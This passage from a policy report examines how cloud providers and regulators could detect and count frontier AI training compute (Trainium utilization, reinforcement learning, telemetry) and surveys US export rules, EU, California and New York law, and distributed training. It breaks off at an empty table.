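
It reaches 10<sup>26</sup> after about 11.5 days. Amazon would bill for 27.6 million chip-hours, which would cost it about $29 million to provide at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.05 per chip-hour.

The answer depends heavily on utilization and number format. AWS gives a peak of 671 teraFLOP/s per chip for 16-bit numbers and 183 for 32-bit numbers.

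| Utilization | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 8-bit | In 16-bit | In 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.0 | 86 | 316 |
| 40% | 11.5 | 43 | 158 |
| 60% | 7.7 | 29 | 105 |
| 100% (theoretical limit) | 4.6 | 17 | 63 |

A model needs the same number of operations whatever the number format, but the format changes how quickly the chip performs them. The tensor engine in each Trainium3 core takes in four times as many 8-bit numbers per cycle as 16-bit ones (AWS). A provider that assumes 8-bit arithmetic when the customer is using 16-bit would therefore overestimate the number of operations in the run almost fourfold.

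Real training runs mix formats. If a customer did four fifths of its operations in 8-bit and the rest in 16-bit, the cluster would need about 17.8 days at 40% utilization, more than 1.5 times as long as with 8-bit alone. AWS lists a second 16-bit peak of 2,517 teraFLOP/s for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips many of the zeros. Using that figure for an ordinary model would also inflate the estimate almost fourfold.

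The bottom row of the table is the most reliable. A customer that has had the cluster for four days cannot have reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations in any of these formats, however good its software is. After ten days, it could have done so in 8-bit but not in 16-bit. A provider can therefore use billing records to rule customers out and save closer checks for the few that remain.

An upper limit is of little help with the largest customers. At 40% utilization, the half a million Trainium2 chips that Project Rainier started with perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four and a half days, whatever Anthropic uses them for. That total could be one big training run, about 30 runs the size of the earlier Ergo example, or several days of answering users. To find out which, the provider has to combine its count with evidence about the kind of work.

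Instead of assuming a utilization rate, a provider can measure it with counters in the chips that record how many instructions they have carried out. These give a much better figure than billing data. But the counters include operations that a developer might not count as part of the model's training, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory. A rule that sets a threshold therefore has to specify whether these operations count.

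Power readings are a poor substitute for counters. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 varied about 13.5-fold with the number format alone, so energy use is a weak guide to the total number of operations.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods work best when training and inference look different, but reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model learns from attempts it generates itself. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that such a run needs a complete inference system alongside the training system, and often extra copies of the model.

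In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour et al. (2026) timed the first 60 steps of training Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Generating the attempts, which is inference, took 49% of the time in an ordinary workload and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

A classifier given a short stretch of this run could easily mistake it for inference. The error could be permanent if a developer used one group of chips for generation and another for learning, because the first group would never perform an optimizer update. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari included ordinary reinforcement learning in their tests. The power method of Kimpson and colleagues searches for a cycle of roughly 0.6 to 3 seconds, but a step that must wait for long answers can take far longer.

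Reinforcement learning also makes compute accounting less certain. If the model learns once from every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but, on these measurements, about half of the time, so average utilization is lower than in ordinary training. With 40% utilization while learning and a third of that while generating, the example cluster would need about 17 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead of 11.5. A regulator would also have to decide whether the operations used to generate attempts count toward the threshold.

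Providers might still be able to detect reinforcement learning from a pattern in the network traffic. After each update, the learning chips have to send the new parameters to the chips that generate text. A model the size of Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes even in a compact format, and a service for ordinary users would not need to replace its whole model every few minutes. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and developers who update only a small part of a model would send much less data.

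*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful to regulators. Developers can now make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer, so some of the computation that matters for safety happens after training. A provider can count that computation, but a threshold for training compute would not cover it.

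### What changes when the provider designs the chip

Amazon has more control over what it can measure on Trainium than on an Nvidia GPU because it designs the chip, writes the firmware and supplies the compiler. AWS says its profiler can trace a program from the customer's PyTorch code down to individual hardware operations. The profiler is a tool for customers, so it shows what the chip can record, not what Amazon collects.

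Future chips could include oversight features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters that count clock cycles or other signs of activity, and reports that carry proof of which chip produced them. A company that designs its own accelerators could add such meters without waiting for Nvidia. Trainium3 might be particularly suitable because it has separate circuits for communication between chips. A counter in those circuits could record how often the chips average their gradients without accessing the gradient values.

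Outside researchers have less to work with. They can buy an Nvidia GPU, attach a probe to it and publish the results, and Gargiulo and Kulp released all 1,610 of their recordings. They can rent a Trainium3 but cannot attach a probe to its power cable in Amazon's data center. That may change after Amazon starts selling Trainium systems in late 2027. Google's TPUs are already in some customers' buildings, but only large companies have them.

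SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Amazon planned to release the code of its kernel compiler and communication libraries, followed by the compiler for whole models. Outsiders could use that code to work out which operations a typical training program would trigger, but they would still need measurements from real clusters to learn how those operations show up in power and network data.

The imbalance matters most when a regulator is supervising the provider itself. Amazon can trust its own hardware readings when it checks a customer that rents chips, because the customer normally controls only its own software. A regulator that receives the same readings has to trust Amazon, which designed the counter, owns the data center, and has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems for checks built into chips. The regulator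 could compare Amazon's figures with readings from a separate power meter or network device, but someone would first have to show that the device works on Trainium.

### Customer confidentiality

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data except to keep their systems running or to meet legal requirements. Heim and colleagues reject routine access to code as a method of oversight because AI developers would be unlikely to put their most valuable secrets on machines that others inspect. They recommend using billing records and technical measurements that reveal the size and type of a job but not its content.

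Even those measurements can be sensitive, because a competitor would benefit from knowing when a training run starts, how large it is and how often it fails. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers they host. Anthropic has warned investors that its suppliers could learn about its business from its orders. A detailed monitoring system would let them learn much more unless strict rules kept the data from the teams that build rival models.

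Very detailed physical measurements can also expose the content of a job. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used power or electromagnetic signals to recover a model's design and parameters. In another experiment, researchers reconstructed users' text from the record of which experts a mixture-of-experts model had chosen. One power reading per second reveals far less, which is a good reason to start with coarse data and collect finer data only when a job looks suspicious.

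*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes giving inspectors temporary access to the code at one data center so that they can label its jobs correctly. They would train a classifier on those labeled jobs, then apply it at other data centers using only coarse measurements. The paper leaves open how much access this would take and whether the classifier would work against a government willing to waste half its chips to hide a training run.

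Confidential computing could allow more precise checks. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner and can sign statements about what ran inside it. A developer could use these statements to prove that it had run a certain safety test, or had left a certain dataset out of training, without showing the provider anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that such proofs still needed validation in real data centers, and that there had been less research on proofs about training than about finished models.

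## What do laws require of compute providers?

Neither US nor EU law currently requires a cloud provider to tell the government that a customer is training a frontier model. The most demanding duty on providers comes from a US export rule concerning Chinese customers, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Laws that use training compute as a threshold impose duties on developers instead.

### Three kinds of rule

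Governments regulate compute in three main ways. Some laws give a developer extra duties once its training run passes a compute threshold. Know-your-customer rules require compute providers to identify their customers. Export controls limit who may buy advanced chips and, since November, who may rent large numbers of them.

| Rule | Threshold | Duty of a cloud provider that only hosts the work |
|---|---|---|
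| US executive order of 2023 | Training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | Report its own large clusters (revoked in January 2025) |
| US customer-identification proposal of 2024 | Any foreign customer, with extra reports on some AI training | Identify customers and report such training (never in force) |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | More than 12 million units of processing performance for Chinese companies | Check customers and get a license |
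| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models of their own, so the last three laws can apply to them as developers.

### The US reporting rules that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created two reporting duties. Developers had to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the government, along with their safety test results and how they protected the models from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second had to report its location and total computing power.

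About 40,000 Trainium3 chips reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The half a million Trainium2 chips that Project Rainier started with reach more than six times that speed. If the order had still been in force, Amazon, as the owner, would have had to report the cluster, and Anthropic would have had to report any large enough training run on it. The government could then have compared the two reports.

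In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would formalize these duties and require quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the regulation.

The US Commerce Department proposed its customer-identification rule for cloud services in January 2024. The rule would have required US providers to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days. The rule was close to the scheme Egan and Heim had proposed a few months earlier, except that its identity checks also applied to small customers.

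The proposal based its identity checks on a January 2021 order on foreign hackers who rent American servers, and its reports on AI training on the order that Trump revoked. Commerce has not issued a final rule on either part. US cloud companies still check customers' identities for billing and to comply with sanctions, but they have no general duty to report large training runs.

A third attempt would have regulated providers indirectly. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the parameters of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. A cloud provider could have been liable for helping a foreign customer train such a model and take it abroad. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*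 (2025), providers were expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### How renting came under export controls

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows that position without abolishing it.

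On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China had required a license since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The same guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS did not define the term.

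The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a company to get a license to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies a "significant" amount of computing power. The requirement covers computing power for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides on license applications case by case.

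BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The rule draws the line at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls use for AI chips:

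TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each input

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result, without the extra speed that some chips gain from skipping zeros. Multiplying by the number of bits makes one 16-bit operation count as much as two 8-bit ones. For Trainium3, the highest result comes from 8-bit arithmetic:

2,517 × 8 = 20,136 TPP

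| Chip | Peak speed used, in teraFLOP/s | TPP | Chips that fit under 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 667 (16-bit) | 10,672 | About 1,120 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 15,832 | About 760 |
| Trainium3 | 2,517 (8-bit) | 20,136 | About 600 |
| Google's Ironwood TPU | 4,614 (8-bit) | 36,912 | About 325 |

Four full Trainium3 UltraServers, with 576 chips in total, would stay just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it. At 40% utilization, a cluster at the limit performs about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> 8-bit operations a second, so it would need more than six months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and over five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The limit is far below what frontier training requires. BIS says it wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a few hundred chips can serve many users.

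The rule limits the computing capacity a customer can use, regardless of how many operations the customer performs. A provider can therefore apply the limit using its rental records, without estimating utilization or working out whether the customer is training a model.

Splitting an order across several buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work as one system. Large cloud companies connect their sites in roughly this way. The law firm suggests they consider separating the capacity they rent to Chinese companies from the rest.

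### Who needs a license, and what they must find out

The rule applies to anyone who exports the chips or passes them on, including a chipmaker, a server dealer or a cloud company that ships chips to its own sites abroad. It also applies after the chips arrive. If a data center in Thailand buys Nvidia GPUs for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a license to do so, even if it had no part in the original export.

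The seller's duty depends on "knowledge", which US export law defines broadly. It includes being aware that something is very likely, and an authority can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A company therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS says that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, a provider has to establish four things:

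- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls it directly or indirectly
- whether the customer is renting for itself or for someone else, since indirect access counts
- how much capacity Chinese companies can use across linked data centers
- whether the work is a commercial recommender system, such as those that online shops and social networks use, because these are exempt

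Ownership is probably the hardest to check. A company registered in Singapore may rent through a reseller and have a parent in Shenzhen that never appears on its invoices. The exemption for recommender systems is the only item on the list that depends on what the customer runs. A provider could ask the customer to describe the work, but recommender systems also use AI chips to train and run models. The telemetry tests in the previous section were meant to separate training from other work, so they are little help in distinguishing a recommender from a language model.

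Providers that were already supplying significant capacity to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about whether these earlier arrangements were legal "contestable". Public comments on the rule are due by January 19, but these providers have to decide before BIS has read them whether to apply for a license.

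The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A local cloud company in Malaysia needs a license to import chips that Amazon or Google can bring in without one. The exemption may reduce smuggling, but it gives US hyperscalers an advantage over smaller competitors in those countries.

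### Export limits on TPUs and Trainium

US export controls apply to custom chips on the same terms as GPUs. The main limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, just below the Nvidia A100's 4,992. Trainium2, Trainium3 and Ironwood all exceed it by a wide margin. Inferentia2 reaches only about 3,040, so its treatment depends on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This test stops companies from avoiding the limit by splitting a fast design into several small chips.

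The controls apply even though TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan and many never pass through the United States. Compute Law Blog explains that US export law still covers a chip made in Taiwan with American design software. The controls also cover computers that contain restricted chips, so they still apply if Amazon sells complete Trainium systems before anything smaller, as it plans to do.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also required chip manufacturers to check that advanced chips are not restricted AI accelerators in disguise. Manufacturers must presume an advanced chip is restricted unless its designer or other evidence meets set conditions. The November rule makes the presumption harder to overcome for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. Amazon and Google are not its main targets, because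 their chips openly exceed the limits and they are American companies.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Compute Law Blog, the change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

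On those figures, Trainium3 would just qualify, with a TPP of 20,136 and bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes a second. Ironwood would fail both tests. But an exporter must also show that the total TPP of the chips it sends to China will be no more than half that of the chips it ships to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Amazon has not started selling Trainium3 to outsiders, so it may have few or no US shipments that count.

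These licenses include a form of know-your-customer rule. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will stop banned users from accessing the chips remotely and list intended cloud customers in certain countries, including China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the buyer must also vet its own customers and users. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under this policy therefore has more explicit duties to identify its customers than AWS does when it rents out chips in Virginia.

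### Renting and selling compared

The law still treats renting more leniently than selling. The table applies the November rule to some simple cases, assuming the customer is not on a US blacklist and the provider has no other Chinese customers.

| What Amazon or Google does | Does it need a US license? |
|---|---|
| Ships chips to its own data center in Malaysia | No, but reports are required |
| Sells chips to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
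| Sells chips to a French company in France | Not usually, unless it knows that they will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |
| Sells a single chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad | Yes |
| Rents 500 Trainium3 chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | No |
| Rents 5,000 Trainium3 chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Yes, unless they run commercial recommender systems |
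| Rents chips in the United States to a Chinese company | Apparently not, because the chips never leave the country |

The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within or between foreign countries. Renting out chips in a Virginia data center involves neither, which explains the last row. BIS may have chosen this approach because it had said for years that renting by itself was not an export. The gap may matter less than it seems, since US authorities can investigate a US data center more easily than one in Malaysia.

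The French example shows how a chip designer's duties change when it sells chips to other companies. While Google kept all its TPUs in its own data centers, it only had to know its own customers. If it sells TPUs to a foreign cloud company, it also has to consider who will rent them. The new owner is responsible for any change of use after the chips are installed, but Google may learn of a change while providing repairs or software, and would then have to reconsider selling that company more chips.

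### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to regulate remote access to chips directly, instead of through controls on chip shipments. The act could therefore also cover data centers in the United States. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it has not become law.

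Two other proposals deal with sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block some sales to China. In early December, lawmakers were considering adding stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill and waiting to learn whether President Trump would agree, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A law would be harder to reverse than the November rule, which the administration can change by itself.

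### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked US order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

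A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence, such as the model's abilities or number of users, indicates the same level of risk.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give developers two ways to estimate training compute. They can calculate it from their hardware, using the formula in the previous section, or from the model's design, counting about six operations per parameter per token for an ordinary language model. Either estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

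Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token on 50 trillion tokens. The design method gives:

6 × (55 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (50 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.65 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs

If the run used 20,000 Trainium3 chips for ten days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, the hardware method gives:

20,000 × (2.52 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 × 864,000 ≈ 1.74 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs

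The estimates differ by about 5%, and both are above the threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have performed 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs in that time, less than half the threshold. A cloud provider therefore could not meet the Commission's standard using its billing records alone.

The EU AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning therefore probably count toward the Act's threshold.

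The guidelines use two further thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs and it can generate text, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified version as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider", and a cloud company does not become one by renting out chips. AWS therefore has no duty under the Act to count the operations in a customer's training run or report the run. Other EU laws require cloud companies to secure their systems and report serious security incidents, but not to look for frontier training. A developer may still need its cloud company's help, because it has to document the computing resources and energy it used.

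### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

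New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and $500 million revenue test. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Neither state imposes duties on a company that only supplies computing power. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. That bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer that rented enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether it intended to do so, and keep records of its payments and internet addresses. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's work promptly. The bill used the same threshold for a large cluster as Biden's order, 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. Governor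 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left these duties out.

State laws can still affect cloud providers through their contracts with developers. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft. A developer that rents all its chips cannot protect the parameters alone, so it needs commitments from its provider about who can enter the building or access the servers. But the state would hold the developer responsible if its published plan proved false.

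### International declarations

The international declarations of late 2026 add no binding duties for compute providers. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China and Google did not sign.

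Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework could include checks on large clusters, but governments have not yet negotiated its contents.

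## Do these levers still work when developers own chips or spread their training?

An independent cloud provider can observe only about half of the computing power that the five largest AI developers use. Most of the rest belongs to the developers' own companies. Training runs spread over the internet are still about a thousand times too small to compete at the frontier, so they do little to weaken oversight today. Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they may cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. Governments could collect more information from chip sellers and from the chips themselves, but most of the tools for this are optional, untested or missing.

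### Developers that own their data centers

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 52% of the 6.1 million used by the five largest developers. Nearly all of it ran in data centers owned by the same company as the lab, though Epoch AI lists some exceptions, such as Meta's deals to rent capacity from Google and CoreWeave. As a provider, SpaceXAI can now observe Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, but no outside provider observes SpaceXAI's own training at Colossus 2.

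Heim and colleagues write that a provider and a developer in the same company have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from fast progress. They raise the same concern about close financial partners, including Amazon and Anthropic. By that standard, even the half of the compute that developers rent does not come from fully independent providers.

They suggest that regulators inspect such companies directly, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps license compute providers. Financial regulators already have experience with corporations that own banks. Protecting whistleblowers is probably the easiest place to start, because it requires no new technology and a frontier training run involves too many employees to be hidden from all of them. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Inspections are harder because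 an inspector at Google would have to rely on counters that Google designed.

### Developers that buy or lease chips

A developer that leaves the cloud still depends on other companies that can see part of what it does. At the data centers Anthropic leases directly, the partner that manages the building can measure electricity use and count the racks, but it may have little access to the chips' own counters. A cloud company can often read those counters through the software it runs underneath the customer's. Some cloud customers already rent "bare metal" servers, on which they control all the software. The provider still controls the network in that case, as Heim and colleagues note, but a building manager may not.

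Anthropic's rent under these leases averages $25 billion a year, about three quarters of its minimum yearly payments to its three cloud providers. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the share to grow.

A reporting rule would have to specify who reports. At one of these sites, different companies may control the building, the chips and the software. If the law covered only companies that "rent out computing power", each could argue that another was responsible. Requiring whoever operates a data center above a certain size to report would avoid this, and would also cover companies that buy TPUs outright.

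### Work divided among providers

A provider can easily recognize a training run that uses several of its own data centers, but when a developer divides the work among several providers, each sees only its part. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring" in finance, where a criminal splits a large payment into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit.

In 2024, some researchers thought a well-chosen compute threshold would make it impractical for developers to avoid oversight by splitting training across cloud providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation uses, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply that much compute.

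The argument is weaker for a run only two or three times the threshold. Anthropic already rents from four large suppliers for ordinary business reasons, so using several providers is not suspicious by itself. Its software assigns jobs across clouds, but that doesn't mean Anthropic could split one large training run among them.

Providers can partly close this gap by reporting the size of a customer's cluster as well as the total operations. At 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, about 11,500 Trainium3 chips can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. If providers reported every customer with a cluster that large, they would catch a developer that did half of a training run with one company and half with another. They could still miss one that used smaller clusters at several companies at once.

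Under the laws described in the previous section, a developer is responsible for the total computing power it uses, wherever it trains. Spreading out the training makes the developer's figures harder to check but doesn't remove its legal duties.

### One company, many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to spread out a training run. A large company can link its own data centers, or many separate participants can train a model together over the internet. The difference matters for oversight because in the first case one company still knows about every site.

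Large companies already spread training across data centers to some extent, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a much larger plan, with 23 sites in the eastern United States drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would process a batch of data in just under five seconds, then average their gradients over 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. Light covers that distance in about 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough. The main constraint is the amount of data. A model with 72 trillion parameters would need connections of 6 million gigabits a second to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less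 than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and that training would take at most 5% longer. The design is theoretical, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power for them.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method needs far less bandwidth than averaging gradients after every training step. Each copy of the model takes many steps alone, then shares only the overall change in its parameters. In a newer version, the copies also don't have to wait for each other. Each sends pieces of its parameters to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and leaves out copies that have failed or fallen behind.

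Google used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of only 2–5 gigabits a second, according to Douillard (2026). Models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The method can also combine different generations of TPU in one run, so older chips remain useful for training.

Google's real experiments used thousands of chips, and its results for very large systems are simulated. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, Google's new method kept 88% of the capacity doing useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) shows that conventional training reaches 58% if it can continue with fewer chips after a failure, which is a fairer comparison.

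Linked sites are mainly a problem for rules that count each data center separately. Biden's executive order, for example, defined a cluster as machines in one data center with fast connections between them. Seven sites just below its reporting limit would together have had more computing power than Project Rainier did at its start. The November 2026 export rule avoids this by counting linked data centers together.

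### Training over the internet

Several groups have trained models on computers owned by many different participants. The table lists the largest runs from 2025 and 2026 that they have publicly described, along with an earlier one for comparison. The compute figures for these runs assume six FLOPs per parameter per token. The table also compares each run with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs to train by Epoch AI's estimate.

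| Run | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | Grok 4's compute compared with the run's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,000 times |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 19,000 times |

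The gap to the newest models is probably wider than the gap to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that anyone with enough hardware could help train. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, and at most 20 participants contributed at a time. Twenty participants with the minimum hardware would have had only 160 GPUs in total, which a small company could rent in one place. Pluralis-8B was closer to a public project. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 computers, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained it over 40 days.

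Communication now takes up little time in such runs. Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so they were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1.

These percentages leave out another loss. A model learns less from each operation when its copies rarely exchange updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend held up to 10,000 copies, a run would need about six times as many operations as in a single data center.

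Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B at 65.6%. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved since then, so the result is weak evidence that distributed training reduces quality only slightly. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B was only 1.6 times as large as Consilience, which suggests that growth has slowed.

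The main obstacle is finding enough chips. A network with the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but not California's of 10<sup>26</sup>. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that an AI network could attract that much hardware.

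Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Participants generate attempts with a copy of the model that can be a few updates old, so they rarely have to wait for each other. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used hundreds of computers this way to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a larger share of training could move away from big clusters.

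Public training projects also raise the question of who the developer is. In Pluralis's system, no participant ever holds the complete model. But both 2026 projects had identifiable organizers. Pluralis ran some of the computers itself, and Covenant used a central program to choose which contributions to accept. A regulator could hold the organizers responsible even if it could not find every participant.

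### When less compute is enough

How soon a fixed threshold loses its reach depends on how fast training methods improve. Estimates vary widely:

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability |
|---|---|
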